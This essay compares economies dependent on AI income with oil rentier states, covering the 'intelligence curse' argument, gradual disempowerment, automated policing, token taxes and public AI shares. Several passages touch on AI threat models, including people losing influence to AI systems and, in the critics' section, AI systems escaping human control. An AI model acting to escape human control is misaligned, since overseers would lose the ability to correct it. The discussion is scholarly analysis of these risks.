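Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out the best-known version of the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. Schools, courts and free speech make workers more productive, so a government that taxes workers gets back some of what it spends on them. If AI can do almost any job more cheaply than a person, that return disappears, and the government gets its revenue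 from taxes on AI companies instead. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for one.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. Rulers of oil states still need soldiers, officials and workers in other industries, but AI could eventually replace those people.

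*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to exploit people. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labor and thought. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that lets faster AI systems decide, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. People could lose influence step by step while every AI system does what its users ask. The comparison with oil is weaker here because AI systems, unlike oil, can make decisions, so rulers could lose control along with everyone else.

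Cullen Hendrix made the comparison for a wider audience in *Foreign Policy* in 2026. According to his article's summary, reproduced on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), societies will become richer but the wealth may not be equally distributed. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's account of the article, modern democracy grew out of bargaining over taxes and labor, which never took place in states such as Qatar. An AI industry with high start-up costs, a few dominant companies and hardly any employees could likewise leave citizens with less say in government.

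Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, are more specific about public finance. They borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can collect by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*))

*α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software, so 1 − *α* is the workers' share. *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, roughly as they do in the United States, the government can collect at most about 46 percent of GDP by taxing work. If the workers' share falls to 10 percent, it can collect less than 10 percent of GDP this way. That is far less than rich countries now spend, so the government would have to tax something else.

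### Checking the claims about oil states

Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A 2023 study by the UN's regional commission for Western Asia estimated that about one in seven Saudi citizens and one in ten Omanis were poor, by standards set for those countries. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children died young in 1971, compared with 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32.

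The claim was roughly true of Venezuela at its worst. Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas classed about three-quarters of Venezuelans as extremely poor in a 2021 survey. But poverty had fallen during the oil boom of the 2000s and became this severe only after oil income collapsed. If oil made the government stop caring about its people, the neglect should have been worst while the money was coming in.

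Drago and Laine are more careful, and say that some rentier states provide generous welfare. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Yet in 2010 Equatorial Guinea lost 109 infants per thousand births. Eibl and Hertog explain welfare spending by the threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

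This explanation matters for the comparison with AI because it means people who pay no taxes can still get something from a ruler by posing a threat. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can return to repression once the threat passes, and that AI could let governments detect nearly all serious threats and use cheap drones against an uprising. Their prediction for autocracies therefore depends on automated policing as much as on money, and oil states offer little evidence about such policing.

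Their use of the Democratic Republic of Congo is less convincing. They point out that it has $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no income. By their own figures, mining supplies about a third of the Congolese government's revenue, and oil about 30 percent of Norway's. Dependence on resources therefore can't explain why the two countries turned out so differently.

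### Comparing the features

The table compares the typical oil state with a rich democracy in which AI companies earn much of the national income. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on people's rights.

| Feature | Typical oil state | Rich democracy with AI income | Effect on rights, compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | Low or none | About half of tax revenue today | Worse, because people have more leverage to lose |
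| Owner of the income | The state | Private companies | Unclear |
| Buyers | Mostly abroad | Many at home | Better, while companies need customers |
| Foreign protector | Often the United States | None for the United States itself | Worse where outside pressure helped |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Still needed | Perhaps replaced | Worse |
| Workers outside the main industry | Still needed, often foreign | Perhaps replaced | Worse |
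| Population | Often small | Often large | Unclear |
| Elections and courts | Often weak or recent | Long established | Better |

Personal income tax and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue in the average OECD country, according to the OECD. Drago and Laine put the share from corporate taxes at 11.5 percent in 2022. Most of the rest comes from taxes on consumption, which people pay largely out of wages. Workers in these countries therefore have leverage that Kuwaitis never had, and they would lose it if AI replaced them.

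No oil state shows what happens when a government stops needing taxes it has collected for generations. People who are used to paying taxes might keep demanding accountability, as Ghanaians and Ugandans demanded it for oil money in de la Cuesta and colleagues' study. But their demands would help only if they could still punish a government that ignored them.

Most oil governments own their oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems. The closest parallel is the period before the nationalizations of the 1970s, when Western companies kept most of the rent and oil did no visible harm to democracy. By analogy, a government that only taxes its AI companies would be less independent of its people than a Gulf monarch is, because it would still have to collect the money from someone else.

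The state would depend on AI companies instead, and those companies could become a post-labor elite themselves. Like the merchants in Bates and Lien's theory, they could get good terms by threatening to move their data centers and profits elsewhere.

Israel's private gas fields show how this can work in an established democracy. Ariel Paz-Sawicki describes them in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026), a summary of research with Lior Herman. After companies found large fields in 2009 and 2010, the finance minister wanted to tax their profits more heavily. The industry lobbied hard, and the Obama administration intervened on behalf of the Texas company that operated the fields. Israel raised the taxes anyway in 2011 and doubled the public's share. But when the competition commissioner tried to break up the gas monopoly in 2015, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened,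 and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90 percent of the gas.

Paz-Sawicki and Herman identified 32 former public officials who had gone to work for the gas industry, including three competition commissioners. Gas owners also had stakes in, or business ties with, the two leading television channels and several newspaper groups. The researchers suggest that gas worsened the later strain on Israel's courts and civil service, but don't claim to have proved it, since the occupation and rising nationalism also put pressure on the country's institutions.

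Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek popularized the argument that private ownership protects people, because a government that doesn't control jobs and credit can't easily punish its opponents (Fortune, 2026). The same article explains why economic liberalization has not reliably produced democracy. Friedman and Hayek's argument also depends on there being many private employers. If a few companies earned most of the income and hired almost nobody, a person who lost a government benefit would have no private employer to turn to.

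Foreigners buy most of a Gulf state's oil, so its ruler doesn't need his subjects to have money. AI companies sell a great deal at home, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP in the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If wages collapsed, the companies would lose customers. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could trade land, energy, computer chips and robots with one another, without ordinary consumers. Even if they are wrong, the need for customers protects incomes more than rights, because a government could send everyone a monthly payment and still close the newspapers.

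If a country imported its AI, its government would lose taxes on wages while the profits went abroad. The country would not be a rentier state, because it would have no windfall to replace the lost taxes.

A foreign protector can also help restore rights, as American pressure helped Kuwaitis get their parliament back. AI may leave Gulf rulers even more dependent on the United States. Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Managing the AI Future* that Gulf states are building large AI sites with American technology partners, and that Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. No outside power could put similar pressure on the United States to restore a right. A country rich from AI might also help other governments resist their people. The Crown Center for Middle East Studies describes how Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and a few other oil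 states have used their wealth to do this since 2011.

**Soldiers, police and officials.** Oil rulers still need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues stress that security forces can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If machines replaced these forces, rulers would no longer face this constraint, which oil never removed. Drago and Laine find an ancient precedent in bronze weapons, which were scarce and so favored a small class of warriors with chariots. Iron was easier to get, and rulers then needed large infantry armies. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* similarly connects modern democracy to mass armies.

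In the example of the two rulers, the oil-funded Ruler B loses 4.5 by breaking a right, 3 of it to repression. Suppose Ruler C has the same income but automated police, so he loses only 0.5 to repression and 2 in total. Both will close the newspapers if they gain 10 by it. But if breaking a right would gain them only 3, Ruler C will break it and Ruler B won't. Automated policing could therefore endanger the ordinary protections that oil rulers leave alone because violating them isn't worth the trouble.

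Governments have begun to automate the work of their officials but are far from finishing. Political scientist Seva Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments disliked it and began to withdraw it in 2019, so the officials it monitored still had enough power to stop it. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

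Gunitsky argues that a ruler would still need a small staff of engineers to build and run the systems. These engineers would have the same kind of leverage as oil workers, though a ruler might accept the damage and replace them, as Chávez did. In the Journal of Democracy, Anastasopoulos and Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) disputes the view that AI makes repression cheap, fast and precise without weaknesses of its own. Unlike an oil well, AI can also help ordinary people. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes activists using it to organize and to expose corruption.

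**Population.** Kuwait's oil brings in roughly $29,000 a year per citizen. The United States would need about $10 trillion a year from AI, a third of its present GDP, to collect as much for each of its roughly 340 million residents. With less, the country might resemble middling oil states such as Algeria and Iraq, where Cammett and colleagues found much heavier repression than in the richest Gulf monarchies. But hundreds of millions of people are harder to control than Qatar's 320,000 citizens, unless policing is automated.

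**Elections and courts.** Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic ones avoided the harm. This agrees with Smith Bravo's finding that oil hardly affected courts in democracies. These findings are the best reason to doubt that AI income would quickly destroy rights in a country like Germany. But Norway, the best-known example, never let oil replace its citizens' taxes, while Venezuela did and lost its independent courts. Old democracies have good defenses against a windfall, but none has yet had a government that could do without its people's work, so those defenses are untested in that situation.

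### What critics say

A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions prevent a resource curse. The objection is right about those two countries. The cross-country studies partly answer it, but the effects they find are often modest and may be confined to the Gulf, so the studies support a weaker claim than Drago and Laine's.

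The same reader found the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, and that a handful of companies or governments will stay roughly level with one another. If AI systems escaped human control, or if one company took a decisive lead, it would matter much less whose taxes the government needs. Drago and Laine answer that they expect progress to be gradual because robots are hard to build, which would leave several competitors in place. The criticism applies less to Kulveit and colleagues' version, since they do not assume that humans stay in charge.

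The two sides also disagree about how much material incentives explain. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they think countries eventually follow incentives, since a country that doesn't will lose to its rivals. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical whatever their earlier customs. If they are right, Norway's fifty years of oil are too few to be reassuring. But a theory that allows such long delays is hard to test against countries that have had oil only since the 1970s.

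### A right to have a human decide

A constitution could give everyone the right to have a human make any official decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a pension or a visa. The European Union's data protection law has contained a narrower version of this right since 2018, with exceptions that include decisions national law authorizes.

**Who could enforce it.** If a computer refuses a woman a disability pension, she could complain to a regulator or go to court. She has little leverage, because she pays little tax and the government saves money by refusing her. Chilton and Versteeg's findings suggest that she needs an organization behind her. The union of the officials who used to decide such cases is the obvious choice, but it will shrink as the government automates their jobs.

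**Who would lose if the government ignored it.** The applicants would lose, while the government would at first lose hardly anything, even in a country that still depends on taxes. Australia's "robodebt" scheme is an example. From 2015 the welfare agency used computers to compare benefit payments with yearly tax records and demanded money back, without an official checking most of the cases. The calculation assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, so it produced false debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Legal aid lawyers brought test cases, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful. It later repaid more than 700 million Australian dollars.

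The people who received those demands were among the least able to put economic pressure on the government. Although it took four years to stop the scheme, they won because they had free lawyers, independent judges and a press that reported their stories. Most of that help would still exist if AI replaced wages as the source of public revenue, provided the government kept paying for legal aid and obeying judges.

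**How a government could suspend it.** A ruler could do it openly by decree, as Kuwait's emir suspended the rule that elections must follow a dissolution. A government that wants to avoid attention has easier ways:

- It could pass a law with exceptions for emergencies, national security or a backlog of cases.
- It could call the computer's decision a recommendation and have an official approve it. If he must approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each.
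- It could take certain people's cases away from the courts, as Kuwait did when it classed decisions about nationality as sovereign acts.
- It could stop training people to make the decisions, so that a judge's order to reconsider a case would take months to carry out. Botswana's San won in court and then waited years in much the same way.

The 72-second review is an example of what Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez call a symbolic safeguard, a procedure for accountability without meaningful enforcement. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard 2026) summarizes their study of six surveillance, policing and propaganda systems. A researcher who coded the constitution of a country with such safeguards would find the right in the text and an official's name on every decision, and might record the right as honored.

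The right to a human decision would also protect people who never apply for a pension, because it keeps officials in jobs where they could jointly refuse to carry out an illegal policy, as in Dragu and Polborn's model. *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), in the Hungarian magazine Mandiner, describes the danger of having no such officials in a state where one system manages welfare payments, access to health care and digital identity and also measures political obedience. Rulers who want such a system have a strong reason to attack this right early. The right is most worth defending in the police and the army, where a refusal matters most.

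### Taxing AI

Irwin and colleagues want to tax tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Companies already bill customers by the token. At a 10 percent rate, a company would owe the government $0.10 for every $1 it bills. The tax would be due where the customer is, so a country without its own AI companies could collect it too.

Companies could underreport their tokens, so the cloud providers that run the models would keep independent counts. If nobody could verify a count, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model. The idea of a standard charge comes from Norway, where officials set a standard price for oil so that companies can't cut their tax bills by reporting low sale prices. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that reliable outside counts and standard rates don't exist yet, and that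 a company running its own models on its own machines might escape the tax.

Irwin and colleagues also expect resistance from the countries where the AI companies are based. When European governments taxed large internet companies, the United States threatened tariffs in return. They suggest that groups of countries, such as the European Union, introduce the tax together.

A token tax could fill a hole in the budget, but the oil evidence suggests it would do little to restore people's leverage. Irwin and colleagues themselves warn that governments will lose interest in citizens once those governments depend on taxes from AI, and a token tax is a tax on AI. A few companies would hand over the money, and consumers would pay their part through prices, perhaps without noticing, as with other indirect taxes.

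Another weakness of the design is that the tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers, which is the source of the political problem. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that one business buys from another, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. Taxing business use as well would protect jobs better but would make many products more expensive.

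In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an AI tax to pay for health insurance and training for people who lose their jobs to AI, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. The newspaper notes that employers pay payroll tax on a person but not on a machine that does the same work. Earmarking the money for displaced workers might make the tax popular, but a government can drop an earmark once nobody can force it to keep it, as Chad did with its oil revenue.

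### Owning a share of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, paid in shares. The shares would go into a public fund, which Sanders argues would grow with the companies. If the companies were together worth $2 trillion, the fund would start with $1 trillion. At Norway's spending rate of 3 percent, it could pay out $30 billion a year, or less than $90 per American. It would replace a meaningful part of people's wages only if the companies' value rose many times over, which is also when people would need it most.

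Such a fund would give the public money but not necessarily control over it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a government becomes the main distributor of AI wealth, the economic problem turns into a political one, since people then depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. Alaskans, for example, depend on their legislature for the yearly dividend from their oil fund. A government that owned half of an AI company would also lose money whenever it regulated that company strictly. In Israel, the public got a larger share of the gas profits, but the gas monopoly survived.

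Governments could instead give the shares to individuals. Someone who owns shares can sell them, collect dividends and sue if an official takes them. Clauses declaring public ownership of oil rarely give citizens these rights. Dividends would also give people income that the government could tax visibly, so a large part of the population would again have taxes to withhold. Mandiner similarly argues that a Norwegian outcome needs wide ownership of capital, shares for employees, computing power for small firms and real legal remedies, and that a basic income would not be enough.

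Individual shares would still depend on courts that protect property, and de Soysa and colleagues found weaker property rights where oil wealth was higher. Owners might also sell cheaply to the few people who could afford to buy, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s. A ban on selling would prevent that but make the shares more like a state benefit, which officials can change.

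Timing would matter as well. When Norway's parliament wrote the law on its fund, nobody was living on the income yet, and the parties still needed the votes and taxes of the people the fund was for.
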